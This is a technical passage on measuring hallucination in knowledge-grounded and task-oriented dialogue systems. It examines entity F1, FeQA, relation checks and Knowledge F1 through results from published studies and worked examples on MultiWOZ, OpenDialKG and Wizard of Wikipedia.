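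This problem often affects language models, because they tend to offer more information than the crowdworkers did. *Synergizing In-context Learning with Hints for End-to-end Task-oriented Dialog Systems* (Saley, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from MultiWOZ. A user asked whether any restaurants in town served proper British food, and the database listed six. The crowdworker replied that there were quite a few and asked which part of town the user preferred, without naming a restaurant. GPT-4 recommended The Oak Bistro and The Copper Kettle, with an address and postcode for each, which added at least six entities that count as errors. MAKER, Wan and colleagues' system, replied "There are no British restaurants". This is false, but it adds at most one error because its only entity is "British".

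Saley and colleagues object instead that GPT-4's reply is too long for a user to take in quickly, especially while driving. That is a reasonable complaint about style, and entity F1 reflects it, but it is unrelated to whether the database supports the reply.

Their remedy was to give GPT-4 hints about the expected reply. Small trained models predicted which types of entity the human reply would contain and whether it would end the conversation, and the prompt also set a maximum reply length. The hints also helped to choose the example dialogues in the prompt. This raised entity F1 on MultiWOZ from 36.47 to 54.99, slightly above MAKER's 54.72. In a similar test with ChatGPT, removing only the hint about entity types lowered the score from 52.99 to 41.85. This hint contains no facts about any restaurant, so most of the gain seems to come from predicting what a crowdworker would mention.

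Human ratings from the same study show how far entity F1 and faithfulness can differ. Two students rated how consistent replies were with the dialogue and the database, on a scale from 1 to 5. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4 with hints got 4.74 and MAKER got 4.29, although their entity F1 scores are almost the same. The human replies got 4.51, below GPT-4, although they are the references for entity F1 and would score 100 on it. The students saw only 60 dialogue contexts across two datasets and agreed only moderately, so the exact differences are uncertain.

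### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

Researchers calculate entity F1 in several ways. Wen and colleagues report both a micro-average and a macro-average, which is the mean of the F1 scores of the individual responses. Suppose a test has three turns:

- In the first, the reference has five entities and the system names all five.
- In the second, the reference has one entity and the system names a different one.
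- In the third, both replies are "You're welcome", with no entities.

The micro-average is 2 × 5 / (6 + 6) = 0.83, and the third turn has no effect on it. For the macro-average, F1 in the third turn is 0/0, so the researcher has to choose a value. The macro-average is 0.67 if that value is 1 and 0.33 if it is 0. Wen and colleagues drop such turns, which gives 0.50. In navigation, their own system had a macro-average of 62.0 and a micro-average of 56.9 on the same responses.

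They also compared exact entities instead of canonical forms, because their system copies values directly from the table. In the coffee example, the exact string "1 mile" matches whichever shop it describes. If the canonical form of a distance includes the name of the place, as it does for an address, the score for the reply about Teavana falls from 0.33 to 0. When Wen and colleagues retrained the key-value model, it scored 29.5 in navigation, compared with 41.3 in the original paper. They attributed the difference to preprocessing, training and the metric, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point gap comes from the metric.

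Entity F1 also depends on the size of the database. In most experiments on MultiWOZ, each dialogue comes with a "condensed" database of seven entries chosen to fit what the user wants, so a system that picks one at random has a fair chance of naming something relevant. Wan and colleagues combined the entries from all the dialogues into one large database and retested several systems. The entity F1 of DF-Net, an earlier neural system, fell from 35.10 to 27.31, and MAKER's fell from 54.72 to 52.12. An assistant in real use would have to search a database more like the large one.

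Papers still often print old and new scores in one table, and Wan and colleagues take many of their baseline scores from earlier papers. On the in-car data, MAKER reaches 71.30 and GPT-4 with hints 72.99, both more than ten points above the human score from 2017. This doesn't show that either system is more faithful than a person. A model trained on thousands of these replies, or given hints from such a model, may predict the crowdworkers' choices better than another crowdworker can. The preparation of the data has also changed.

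### Comparing with the triples instead

Open-ended conversation leaves people even more freedom in what to mention. OpenDialKG is a collection of about 15,000 conversations on films, books, music and sport. When one crowdworker brings up an entity, the other sees facts one or two steps from it in a large part of Freebase, a public knowledge graph. The second worker can base the reply on a path of these facts or just chat. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2023) counts 1,190,658 triples and 100,813 entities in the graph, and finds no gold knowledge for 51% of the data. According to *Learning Knowledge Bases with Parameters for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2020), the recorded paths are incomplete in most dialogues.

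Even the human replies often go beyond the graph. *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) found that 54.80% of these replies mention an entity that appears neither in the conversation nor among the facts one step from its topic.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RHO (ρ)*, therefore leave the reference response out. (RHO is their dialogue model, which combines word vectors with vectors learned from the graph.) A named entity recogniser, which is a program that finds names in text, extracts the entities in the response u and in the dialogue history H. The target set S contains the entities in H together with those in the supplied triples K. Then

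precision = |E(u) ∩ S| / |E(u)|

recall = |E(u) ∩ S| / |S|

where E(u) is the set of entities in the response. Only precision bears on hallucination, because recall just shows how many of the available names the response repeats.

Suppose K consists of (Inception, directed by, Christopher Nolan) and (Inception, starring, Leonardo DiCaprio), and the user has said "Tell me about Inception". S then has three entities. For exact matching of names, some possible responses score as follows:

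| Response | Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Nolan directed Inception and Leonardo DiCaprio stars in it | faithful | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Leonardo DiCaprio directed Inception and Christopher Nolan stars in it | hallucinated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Christopher Nolan directed it | faithful | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Inception is a comedy | hallucinated | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
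| Steven Spielberg directed Inception | hallucinated | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Nolan directed it and DiCaprio stars in it | faithful | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second response swaps the two roles and still has an entity F1 of 1.0, because a set of names doesn't record how they are related. Entity F1 does detect Spielberg, a name from outside the source. But if the user had asked "Did Steven Spielberg direct Inception?", his name would be in H, and the answer "Yes, Steven Spielberg directed Inception" would have a precision of 1.0.

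The claim that *Inception* is a comedy contains no unsupported name. Ji and colleagues report a real error of this kind by their own model. K said that Nicolas Cage starred in *Windtalkers*, and when the user asked about the film's genre, RHO answered that it was a sci-fi film starring Cage. Both names are in the source but the genre is not. (The human reply called it a thriller, which K does not support either.)

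The last response in the table is correct but uses surnames, which do not match the full names in K. A list of aliases would solve this case, but someone has to compile it for each entity. Names can also be hard to recognise. One OpenDialKG example in Dziri and colleagues' paper has triples about the novelist Kylie Scott, whose books include *Play*, *Deep* and *Trust*. A recogniser can easily mistake these titles for ordinary words. If it does, a faithful reply gets no credit for naming them, and an invented title of the same kind does not lower precision.

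### Entity precision and human judgements

Ji and colleagues also had people judge 100 responses from each of four systems. Two were the language models GPT-2 and BART, with Neural Path Hunter added to replace unsupported entities in their responses. The other two were versions of RHO. The full version generates several candidate responses and keeps the one from which a second model can best trace the supplied triples.

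| System | Entity precision (%) | Entity recall (%) | Hallucinated, by human judgement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter | 95.61 | 33.39 | 27.3 |
| BART with Neural Path Hunter | 96.44 | 44.12 | 25.0 |
| RHO without the choice among candidates | 98.26 | 50.74 | 19.3 |
| RHO | 98.53 | 51.77 | 18.3 |

Precision ranks the four systems in the same order as the human judgements do, so it has some value for comparing similar systems, but it is a poor measure of how often they hallucinate. Only 1.47% of RHO's entities were unsupported. Even if every response had three entities and each unsupported one fell in a different response, this would affect about 4% of responses, far fewer than the 18.3% that people marked as hallucinated. Most of RHO's hallucinations must therefore have been of a kind that entity precision does not count. About 8% of the judgements were of intrinsic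 hallucination, where the response contradicts the source, for example by swapping two roles.

The F1 scores are harder to interpret. RHO's entity F1 was 72.29, compared with 53.96 for GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter, a relative increase of 34%. Most of this comes from recall, which rose by 18 points while precision rose by 3. Higher recall means that RHO repeated more of the names in the triples and the conversation, but it doesn't show that RHO invented less. The F1 scores also don't match the precision and recall columns. RHO's precision of 98.53 and recall of 51.77 give an F1 of 67.9, not 72.29. Averaging over responses cannot explain the difference, since the mean of the individual F1 scores can never exceed the F1 of the mean precision and mean recall. The columns probably cover different sets of responses.

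### Neural Path Hunter

Dziri and colleagues built Neural Path Hunter to find unsupported entities in a response and replace them with entities from the knowledge graph. They first asked people to label 1,500 responses from a GPT-2 model trained on OpenDialKG, 300 for each of five ways of choosing the next word. When the model always took the most probable word, 17.66% of responses had only extrinsic hallucinations (additions that the source does not support), 2.00% had only intrinsic ones and 1.66% had both. When it sampled from the 20 most probable words, these figures rose to 28.33%, 7.00% and 5.00%. Extrinsic hallucinations were therefore the most common kind, and many of them were wrong names.

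The first part of Neural Path Hunter is a critic, a classifier that reads the history, the triples and the response and marks each word as hallucinated or not. No labelled data existed for this, so Dziri and colleagues made some by damaging human replies in two ways:

- In 60% of cases they replaced an entity with another of the same type that was not in the history or the nearby graph.
- In the other 40% they swapped subject and object. "Crescendo was written by Becca Fitzpatrick" became "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo".

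The second part replaces the entities that the critic has marked. It hides each one, and a language model turns the surrounding text into a vector q, which represents the relation that the missing entity should have to the topic of the conversation. The program scores every triple (topic, q, candidate) in the part of the graph around the topic and inserts the highest-scoring candidate. In a conversation about Roald Dahl, for example, GPT-2 wrote that he was also the author of *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*. Neural Path Hunter changed these to *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. In a test with entities hidden in human replies, the correct one ranked first 73% of the time and in the top three 92% of the time.

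To measure the effect, Dziri and colleagues used the critic's own count of hallucinated responses and FeQA, a metric from research on summarization. FeQA works in three steps:

1. A program generates questions from the response, each with an answer in the response.
2. A question-answering model answers the same questions from the source, which here consists of the history and the nearby triples, written out as rough sentences such as "Crescendo written by Becca Fitzpatrick".
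3. The score is the average word F1 between the two answers.

FeQA can detect the swapped roles in the *Inception* example. From the false response, it generates the question "Who directed Inception?" with the answer "Leonardo DiCaprio". The source's answer is "Christopher Nolan", which shares no words with that, so the F1 is 0. But if the generated question is "What did Leonardo DiCaprio direct?", a question-answering model that must give an answer would probably output "Inception", and the false claim would get full marks.

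The next table shows results for three dialogue systems before and after Neural Path Hunter. For the last column, people judged 200 responses per system that the critic had marked as hallucinated.

| System | FeQA | Hallucinated, by the critic (%) | Still hallucinated among marked responses, by human judgement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-KG | 26.54 → 28.98 | 19.04 → 11.72 | 97.5 → 56.5 |
| AdapterBot | 23.11 → 27.21 | 26.68 → 18.51 | 95.5 → 59.0 |
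| GPT2-KE | 19.54 → 26.21 | 28.87 → 20.34 | 97.0 → 58.5 |
| Human replies | 33.34 | 5.2 | – |

The critic is not an independent measure of improvement, because Neural Path Hunter changes exactly the words that the critic flags. The critic also received the newly retrieved facts when it scored the repaired responses. The human judgements are better evidence, and they support an improvement. When the critic flagged a response, people almost always agreed, and the repair fixed about two in five of these responses, while more than half still contained a hallucination.

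The gains in FeQA are 2.4, 4.1 and 6.7 points. Dziri and colleagues report an improvement of 20.35%, which is the mean of the three relative gains. Human replies scored only 33.34 out of 100, perhaps because many of them add unsupported entities and because the rough sentences are hard for a question-answering model to use. Ji and colleagues later calculated a score of 40.83 for GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter, compared with 28.98 in the earlier paper, where 40.83 would have beaten the human replies. A FeQA score therefore means little unless it is compared with scores calculated by the same researchers.

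Some repairs fail because the program corrects names without checking the whole claim. In one dialogue about the footballer Wayne Rooney, the user asked whether he was married to Coleen Rooney. The only supplied triple gave his nationality. GPT-2 answered that he was married to Caroline Wozniacki, and Neural Path Hunter changed this to "Yes, he is married to United Kingdom". The repair raised entity precision from 0 to 1.0 because the United Kingdom is in the triple and Wozniacki is not.

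### Checking the relations

The critic learned from swapped sentences, but its test results provide little evidence that it can detect the *Inception* error. Dziri and colleagues tested it on 500 GPT-2 responses in which people had marked the hallucinated words. It had a precision of 83.05%, a recall of 61.02% and an F1 of 70.35%. A version trained only on swaps had an F1 of 37.73%. The responses came from the method that always takes the most probable word, where fewer than 4% of responses had an intrinsic hallucination. The test therefore probably contained fewer than 20 such cases, too few to show much about how well the critic detects swaps. The training examples were also easier than the *Inception* one. A classifier can reject "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo" without reading the triples because a book cannot write a person, but the *Inception* error is more plausible because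 Leonardo DiCaprio could have directed a film.

Newer methods also convert the response into triples or a graph, then compare it with the source. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) describes GraphEval+, which extracts triples from both texts, matches each response triple to the source triples closest in meaning, and uses natural language inference to check whether they support it. For the swapped response, it would have to determine whether "Inception, directed by, Christopher Nolan" supports "Leonardo DiCaprio, directed, Inception", which should be easy for a good model. *Graph Alignment Topology as an Inductive Bias for Grounding Detection* (2026) uses graphs of sentence meaning, which record who did what to whom. It links matching parts of the two graphs and trains a neural network to classify the response as supported or unsupported. Both methods keep the information that entity F1 discards,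 so they can in principle catch the swap.

Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, measure how much a check on relations adds. They work on legal documents, where confusing a tenant with a landlord is a serious error, and calculate two scores:

entity grounding (EG) = entities in the response that also occur in the source or the question / entities in the response

relation preservation (RP) = relations in the response that match one in the source or the question / relations in the response

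A relation matches only if both its entities match and the labels are compatible. The combined score is α·EG + (1 − α)·RP, with α around 0.7. For the swapped *Inception* response, EG is 1 and RP is 0, so the combined score is 0.70 despite the error. If the program did not recognise the surname in the correct response "Nolan directed Inception", EG would be 0.5 and RP would be 0, giving a combined score of 0.35.

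To test these scores, Noël and colleagues made false answers by replacing names, for example one company with another, and by adding logical contradictions such as inconsistent calculations. They did not swap the roles of two parties who both appear in the document. They report AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. Entity grounding alone reached 0.87, relation preservation alone 0.65 and the two combined 0.89. Replacing names favours the entity score, so these figures may understate the value of checking relations. They also reflect how hard it is to extract relations reliably, since the program has to find the same relation in two differently worded texts.

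Dialogue makes this harder because replies are short. Utterances in the in-car data average nine words, while the legal texts averaged 520 to 650 words and 24 to 33 entities. On TruthfulQA, a set of general questions with about 85 words and six entities per example, AUC fell to 0.42, which is worse than chance, and over 70% of the graphs were empty or nearly empty.

Aliases and pronouns need separate treatment. *KEA Explain* (2025) describes a system that works out which mentions refer to the same entity, then links each entity to its entry in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. This should match "Nolan" with "Christopher Nolan". But the system uses Wikidata's facts about those entities as ground truth, so it checks whether a claim is true rather than whether K supports it. It would accept the correct genre of *Windtalkers* even though K doesn't include it.

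Comparison with a reference answer is still used for language models that work from triples. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) labels each output as truthful or hallucinated in the style of SQuAD, a question-answering dataset in which answers are scored against reference answers. This catches the swap if the question is "Who directed Inception?", because only one name is right. If the user says "Tell me about Inception", a reference answer would probably contain all three names, as the false response would.

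## Knowledge F1 on Wizard of Wikipedia

Entity F1 ignores every word that isn't a name or a value. Knowledge F1 (KF1) counts all the words a response shares with the supplied text, so it needs no list of slots or entities and works on an ordinary sentence from Wikipedia. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) used it to test whether a chatbot that searches Wikipedia before replying makes up less than one that relies on what it learned in training.

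### Replying with and without a search

Most of their systems used BART-Large, a language model with about 400 million parameters, which they trained to predict the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia. The basic version saw only the conversation. The others also had a retriever, a second neural network that turns the conversation into a vector and looks for similar vectors among 21 million passages of 100 words from Wikipedia. It usually passed on the five best matches, which the systems combined in different ways:

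- RAG-Sequence writes a separate reply from each passage, then weighs these replies against each other.
- RAG-Token can draw on a different passage for each word.
- FiD-RAG encodes each passage separately but consults all of them together as it writes.

("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation and "FiD" for fusion-in-decoder.)

The usual score for such systems was F1 against the reference response. Shuster and colleagues suspected that a system could raise this score by copying common words from its passages without using their information, so they added two scores, KF1 and Rare F1.

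### The two formulas

KF1 is ordinary F1 with the human speaker's knowledge text K as the target:

KF1 = 2m / (|u| + |K|)

where m is again the number of shared words. Papers usually print the average over all responses, multiplied by 100. In Wizard of Wikipedia, K is the sentence that the wizard clicked on before replying. The passages that the model itself retrieved play no part in the formula. (The idea was not entirely new in 2021. Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, credit KF1 to a 2019 paper on how dialogue models select knowledge.)

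Rare F1 compares the response with the reference response instead, and leaves out common words. To decide which words are common, Shuster and colleagues ranked all the words in the dataset's human messages by frequency. The most frequent words, which together make up half of the text, do not count. Suppose a tiny dataset of 100 words contains "I" 30 times, "the" 20 times and 50 other words once each. "I" and "the" fill the first half, so only the other 50 words are rare. Then

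Rare F1 = 2r / (rare words in u + rare words in the reference response)

where r is the number of rare words they share. Researchers can calculate this for any dataset with human replies, even if nobody recorded what the humans were reading. But like any comparison with the reference response, it can reward a model for repeating something the human made up.

### What people and simple programs score

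Shuster and colleagues scored two extreme cases, a program that repeats the human reply and one that repeats K. The table compares these with BART-Large when it receives no knowledge, when it retrieves five passages with RAG-Token, and when it receives K itself.

| Response | F1, Wizard | KF1, Wizard | Rare F1, Wizard | F1, CMU-DoG | KF1, CMU-DoG | Rare F1, CMU-DoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
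| Human reply | 100 | 35.9 | 100 | 100 | 5.21 | 100 |
| K repeated | 35.9 | 100 | 39.5 | 5.21 | 100 | 2.59 |
| BART, no knowledge | 21.0 | 17.7 | 14.8 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| BART with retrieval | 22.5 | 26.0 | 17.8 | 14.8 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| BART with K | 39.1 | 61.2 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 8.6 | 7.7 |

The figure 35.9 appears twice because F1 is symmetric. Scoring the human reply against K gives the same result as scoring K against the human reply.

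On Wizard of Wikipedia, retrieval raised F1 by only 1.5 points but KF1 by 8.3. Shuster and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from using relevant knowledge, which F1 hardly registers. F1 also gives little reason to prefer a conversational model to a parrot. Reciting K gets 35.9, only 3.2 points less than the model that was trained to turn K into a reply, and none of their retrieval systems reached 24. (The comparison with retrieval is unfair in one way, since the reciting program has to be told which sentence to recite.)

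A model can score well above 0 on KF1 without being given the knowledge. BART scores 17.7 this way, partly because English sentences often share words such as "the" and "is", and partly because the conversation has already mentioned the topic. BART was also pretrained on Wikipedia and may have memorized some of it.

A KF1 of 100 is a poor target because it means that the response consists of exactly the words of K, in any order. The wizards, who were told not to parrot their sentence, scored 35.9. BART scored 61.2 with K in its input, so it reused far more of the wording than the wizards did. An increase from 17.7 to 35.9 probably reflects better use of the knowledge. Above 35.9, a higher score could mean that the model adds less of its own, which is good for faithfulness, or just that it copies more, and KF1 cannot distinguish the two.

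On CMU-DoG, human replies score 5.21, lower than BART when it is given only the film's title. Taken at face value, this would mean that people who were reading about the film used less knowledge than a model that had only its title. Giving BART the right section of the article raises its score by only 2 points.

Length probably explains much of this. K averages about 215 words in CMU-DoG, so a 10-word reply taken entirely from K scores only 20/225, or 8.9. The score also rises with the length of the reply. If a person writes 10 words, 6 of which occur in K, and a model writes 20 words, 8 of which occur in K, the person has the higher share (60% against 40%) but the lower KF1 (12/225 = 5.3 against 16/235 = 6.8). Precision alone would avoid this, and some researchers train models to raise it. The workers' opinions of the film also lowered their score. On this dataset, then, KF1 is a poor measure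 of how well anyone used the document.

### Comparison with human ratings

The best evidence for KF1 comes from ratings of 100 responses per model, on Wizard of Wikipedia topics that the models had not seen in training. The raters, who were researchers from the same laboratory, saw the conversation, the human reply, K, and the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the response. They marked whether the response contained some correct information, whether it contained any factual errors, and whether it made them want to continue the conversation.

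Without retrieval, 68.2% of BART's responses contained a hallucination in this sense. The table shows F1 and KF1 for the eight systems with retrieval, measured on the validation data for unseen topics. The two RAG-Turn systems search separately for different turns of the conversation, and the re-ranker is an extra network that reorders the retrieved passages.

| System | Passages | F1 | KF1 | Hallucinated (%) | Engaging (%) |
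|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 22.0 | 25.5 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 20.3 | 24.6 | 9.6 | 71.2 |
| RAG-Turn, document then turn | 5 | 21.1 | 24.3 | 15.6 | 73.0 |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 21.7 | 22.7 | 17.0 | 77.4 |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 22.7 | 22.3 | 19.8 | 81.4 |
| RAG-Token with re-ranker | 5 | 22.6 | 24.4 | 20.9 | 77.9 |
| RAG-Turn, document only | 5 | 22.0 | 23.3 | 21.0 | 85.0 |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 81.9 |

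Hallucination fell a great deal with every kind of retrieval, but it rose when a system received 25 passages instead of 5, from 7.9% to 19.8% for FiD-RAG and from 17.0% to 21.5% for RAG-Token. With about 100 responses per model, chance could easily explain the increase for RAG-Token, but less easily the one for FiD-RAG. One plausible cause is that these systems combine facts from different passages, and 25 passages contain more facts that don't belong together.

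F1 did not reflect this. It stayed at 21.7 for RAG-Token and rose from 22.0 to 22.7 for FiD-RAG. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the human replies, improved in both cases. KF1 fell by 1.6 points for RAG-Token and 3.2 for FiD-RAG. With 100 passages, FiD-RAG still had an F1 of 21.4, but its KF1 was down to 16.6, close to the 15.0 that BART scored without retrieval on the test set for unseen topics. RAG-Sequence, which does not mix passages, kept a KF1 of about 24 however many it received.

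Across the models, Shuster and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between KF1 and the hallucination rate, compared with −0.84 for Rare F1 and −0.55 for ordinary F1. These correlations depend heavily on BART without retrieval, which is far from the other models on every measure. Recalculated from the table for the eight retrieval systems alone, the correlation is about −0.7 for KF1 and about +0.5 for F1, so among these systems a higher F1 went with more hallucination. Eight systems are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but KF1 was clearly the better indicator of hallucination.

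KF1 was still an imperfect guide to hallucination. RAG-Token with the re-ranker and the first RAG-Turn system had almost the same KF1 (24.4 and 24.3), but hallucinated in 20.9% and 15.6% of responses. KF1 also correlated negatively with engagingness (−0.66). RAG-Sequence had the second-best KF1 and the second-best hallucination rate, but raters found it the least engaging. Shuster and colleagues think some models stick too closely to the retrieved text.

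The ratings also measure something slightly different from faithfulness. Raters judged whether a response was false, not whether K or a retrieved passage supported it, so a true but unsupported remark did not count as a hallucination. Raters could also see K, which made responses that repeated it easier to confirm than claims from elsewhere. This may have made KF1 look slightly better than it is.

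Elsewhere in the paper, KF1 is the only evidence of hallucination. For example, Shuster and colleagues compared methods for choosing the words of a reply. Beam search, which looks for the most probable reply as a whole, gave one FiD-RAG system an F1 of 22.8 and a KF1 of 27.8. Nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the most probable ones, gave 22.5 and 23.5 when limited to a narrow set of words. They take the drop in KF1 as a sign of more hallucination, which is plausible, but nobody checked by reading the responses. They also found that KF1 fell from 23.9 to 20.2 as the BlenderBot dialogue model grew from 90 million to 3 billion parameters, while F1 stayed at about 21. They suggest that the larger model relies more on its own fluency and less on the passages.

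### A faithful response to a different passage

KF1 measures how much a model's response overlaps with the knowledge sentence the human used. A system with retrieval first has to find that sentence, but in these experiments the sentence was among the five retrieved passages in only 36.8% of turns on familiar topics and 33.7% on unseen ones. In the other two thirds of turns, a model could follow its passages perfectly and still get a low score.

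One of the printed examples is about the footballer Thierry Henry. The wizard wrote "He was good. he is a retired French professional footballer". Suppose K was the 8-word sentence "Thierry Henry is a retired French professional footballer". FiD-RAG answered "I love him too!" and added that Henry was born in 1977 and was the manager of Monaco. The copy of Wikipedia that it searched supports both facts, though Henry had left Monaco by the time the paper came out. The reply's 18 words include only "is" and "French" from K, so KF1 is 4/26 = 0.15.

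BART without retrieval generated a reply describing Henry as "a great player" who was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. The reply has 17 words and shares "is" and "a" with K, so its KF1 is 4/25 = 0.16. This invented biography scores very slightly higher than the supported one.

Changing only the retriever can change KF1 substantially. When Shuster and colleagues replaced FiD's retriever, which was trained for question answering, with one trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, KF1 rose from 22.5 to 30.0, while F1 barely changed, from 21.2 to 21.1. The second system had better passages, but it may not have been more faithful to them. RAG-Token's KF1 on unseen topics also rose, from 22.7 to 26.3, when they limited its search to the opening paragraphs of articles covered by the dataset.

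This also complicates the result about 25 passages. A model with more passages can say more that is supported but absent from K, so KF1 would probably fall even if hallucination stayed the same. The human ratings show that hallucination did rise, at least for FiD-RAG. There are no ratings to show whether the further fall in KF1 at 50 and 100 passages comes from hallucination, supported content outside K, or both.

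This problem disappears if the model receives K directly, as in many later experiments, because the model, the human and the metric then all use the same text. Even then, a response that shares words with K may not express the same content.

### A reversed fact about French cuisine

Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, collected responses by two dialogue systems on Wizard of Wikipedia, including one by a system called dodecaDialogue. K was

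"During that time, French cuisine was heavily influenced by Italian cuisine."

and the system wrote

"in that time italian cuisine was influenced by french cuisine"

which reverses who influenced whom. K has 11 words and the response has 10. They share "that", "time", "italian", "was", "influenced", "by" and "french" once each and "cuisine" twice, so m = 9 and KF1 is 18/21 = 0.857. The only word in the response that does not occur in K is "in".

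The invented paraphrase "Italian cooking shaped French food enormously back then" means the same as K, but only two of its 8 words, "Italian" and "French", occur in K. Its KF1 is 4/19 = 0.211, about a quarter of the false sentence's score. The table adds other possible responses.

| Response | Supported by K | Words | Shared | KF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K, word for word | yes | 11 | 11 | 1.00 |
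| K with "not" before "heavily" | no | 12 | 11 | 0.96 |
| The response with the roles reversed | no | 10 | 9 | 0.86 |
| K, then "I love both of them, what is your favourite dish?" | yes, apart from the opinion | 21 | 11 | 0.69 |
| That was by far the best meal I had during my holiday | no | 12 | 4 | 0.35 |
| Italian cooking shaped French food enormously back then | yes | 8 | 2 | 0.21 |
| Yes, from Italy | yes, if the user asked whether French cooks had borrowed ideas | 3 | 0 | 0.00 |

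Adding "not" to a response barely lowers KF1 because it is a single word, and the drop shrinks as K gets longer. Changing a date also has little effect. In another K from the collection, Sephora is a French chain of cosmetics stores founded in 1969. If a response copies its 11 words but changes the year to 1854, KF1 is 20/22 = 0.91.

The actual response to that K was much further off, calling Sephora "an american fashion company founded in 1854". It shared only "founded" and "in" with K, and its KF1 of 4/21 = 0.19 was appropriately low. Overlap is good at detecting responses that depart from K altogether, but it often misses those that stay close to K and change a crucial word.

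KF1 penalizes friendly replies for their extra length. Adding a remark and a question to the verbatim copy lowers KF1 from 1.00 to 0.69, although the information is the same and the reply suits a conversation better. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found a similar effect in question answering, where F1 compares the output with a reference answer. Across 171,228 answers, F1 drifted down as models received more passages and wrote longer answers, while the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the output held steady.

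In the experiment by Shuster and colleagues, KF1 fell with 25 passages but F1 did not. Longer replies probably don't explain the drop, because F1 has the same formula with a different target and so should have fallen too.

The sentence about the holiday meal has nothing to do with culinary history, but it outscores the faithful paraphrase because it shares "that", "was", "by" and "during" with K. KF1 could avoid this by ignoring common words, as Rare F1 does. If the common words here are "in", "during", "that", "time", "was", "by", "back" and "then", the holiday meal's score falls to 0 and the paraphrase's rises to 4/12 = 0.33. But the reversed response's score also rises, from 0.86 to 10/11 = 0.91, because all five of its remaining words occur in K. Ignoring common words removes accidental matches, but it doesn't detect a reversal, which uses the right rare words in the wrong places.

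Honovich and colleagues report the average overlap with K for a larger set of real responses, which they had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with K. Consistent responses shared more words with K on average. The averages for consistent and inconsistent responses were 0.43 and 0.30 for dodecaDialogue, and 0.53 and 0.27 for the other system, MemNet. The cuisine response is unusual because its score of 0.86 is twice the average for consistent responses from the same system, dodecaDialogue.

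The sample was not clearly biased for or against the metric. Honovich and colleagues looked for inconsistent responses that read well, which are harder to detect. They also left out consistent small talk that did not refer to the supplied knowledge, and including it would have lowered the average score for correct responses.

### Models with different habits

KF1 becomes less reliable when the models it compares differ in how much they copy. Choi and colleagues gave several models the correct K on Wizard of Wikipedia and reported KF1 together with a measure of copying,

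K-Copy = 1 − LD(u, K) / max(|u|, |K|)

where LD is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A verbatim copy has a distance of 0 and a K-Copy of 1. They suggest that an average of 70% or more is a sign that a model is just handing back its source.

They compared ChatGPT, in a version from March 2023, with Flan-T5-XL, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on its own and with two methods that steer it towards K. Both methods use a classifier that predicts whether the text so far will stay supported. FUDGE applies it to one word at a time, and KCTS, their own method, also looks ahead. Three people then rated 100 responses per system for groundedness on a scale up to 3, and marked those that were unnatural copies of K. (Two of the three were authors of the paper.)

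| System | KF1 | K-Copy (%) | Groundedness, human | Groundedness without the copies | Unnatural copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 49.4 | 39.7 | 2.62 | 2.60 | 4 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 34.5 | 37.1 | 1.95 | 1.81 | 12 |
| Flan-T5-XL with FUDGE | 55.3 | 54.0 | 2.19 | 1.97 | 21 |
| Flan-T5-XL with KCTS | 56.1 | 51.9 | 2.37 | 2.24 | 17 |

KF1 ranks the three versions of Flan-T5-XL in the same order as the raters did. But it ranks ChatGPT below FUDGE, although the raters found ChatGPT clearly better grounded. ChatGPT reworded K more often, and KF1 penalizes rewording. ChatGPT's lead in the raters' groundedness scores grows from 0.43 to 0.63 points when the responses they marked as copies are excluded, because copies are easy to ground and FUDGE had many more of them.

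GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, is a more extreme case. Its KF1 was 25.9, compared with 34.5 for plain Flan-T5-XL. Yet UniEval, a trained evaluator that answers yes-or-no questions about a text, gave GPT-3.5 92.4 for groundedness and Flan-T5-XL 75.7. UniEval makes errors too, but a gap this large suggests that KF1 was mainly measuring style.

A rise in KF1 is fairly good evidence of more faithful knowledge use if the model and K are unchanged and the level of copying stays roughly the same. KF1 can score the less faithful model higher when the models being compared write differently.

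### KF1 since 2025

Language models now reword more freely than BART did, and KF1 seems to be used less. Recent papers that measure word overlap often compare the output with a human answer instead of K. *Efficient Tuning of Large Language Models for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation* (2025) reports F1, BLEU and ROUGE against the reference responses in Wizard of Wikipedia, along with ratings by language models and people. *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA* (2026) uses F1 against reference answers as its main score for generated text, and takes the best match if a question has several. *CDS4RAG* (2026), which tunes the settings of retrieval systems, optimises the same kind of F1. Comparing with a reference answer is reasonable for short answers to factual questions, but it doesn't show whether the retrieved text supported the answer.

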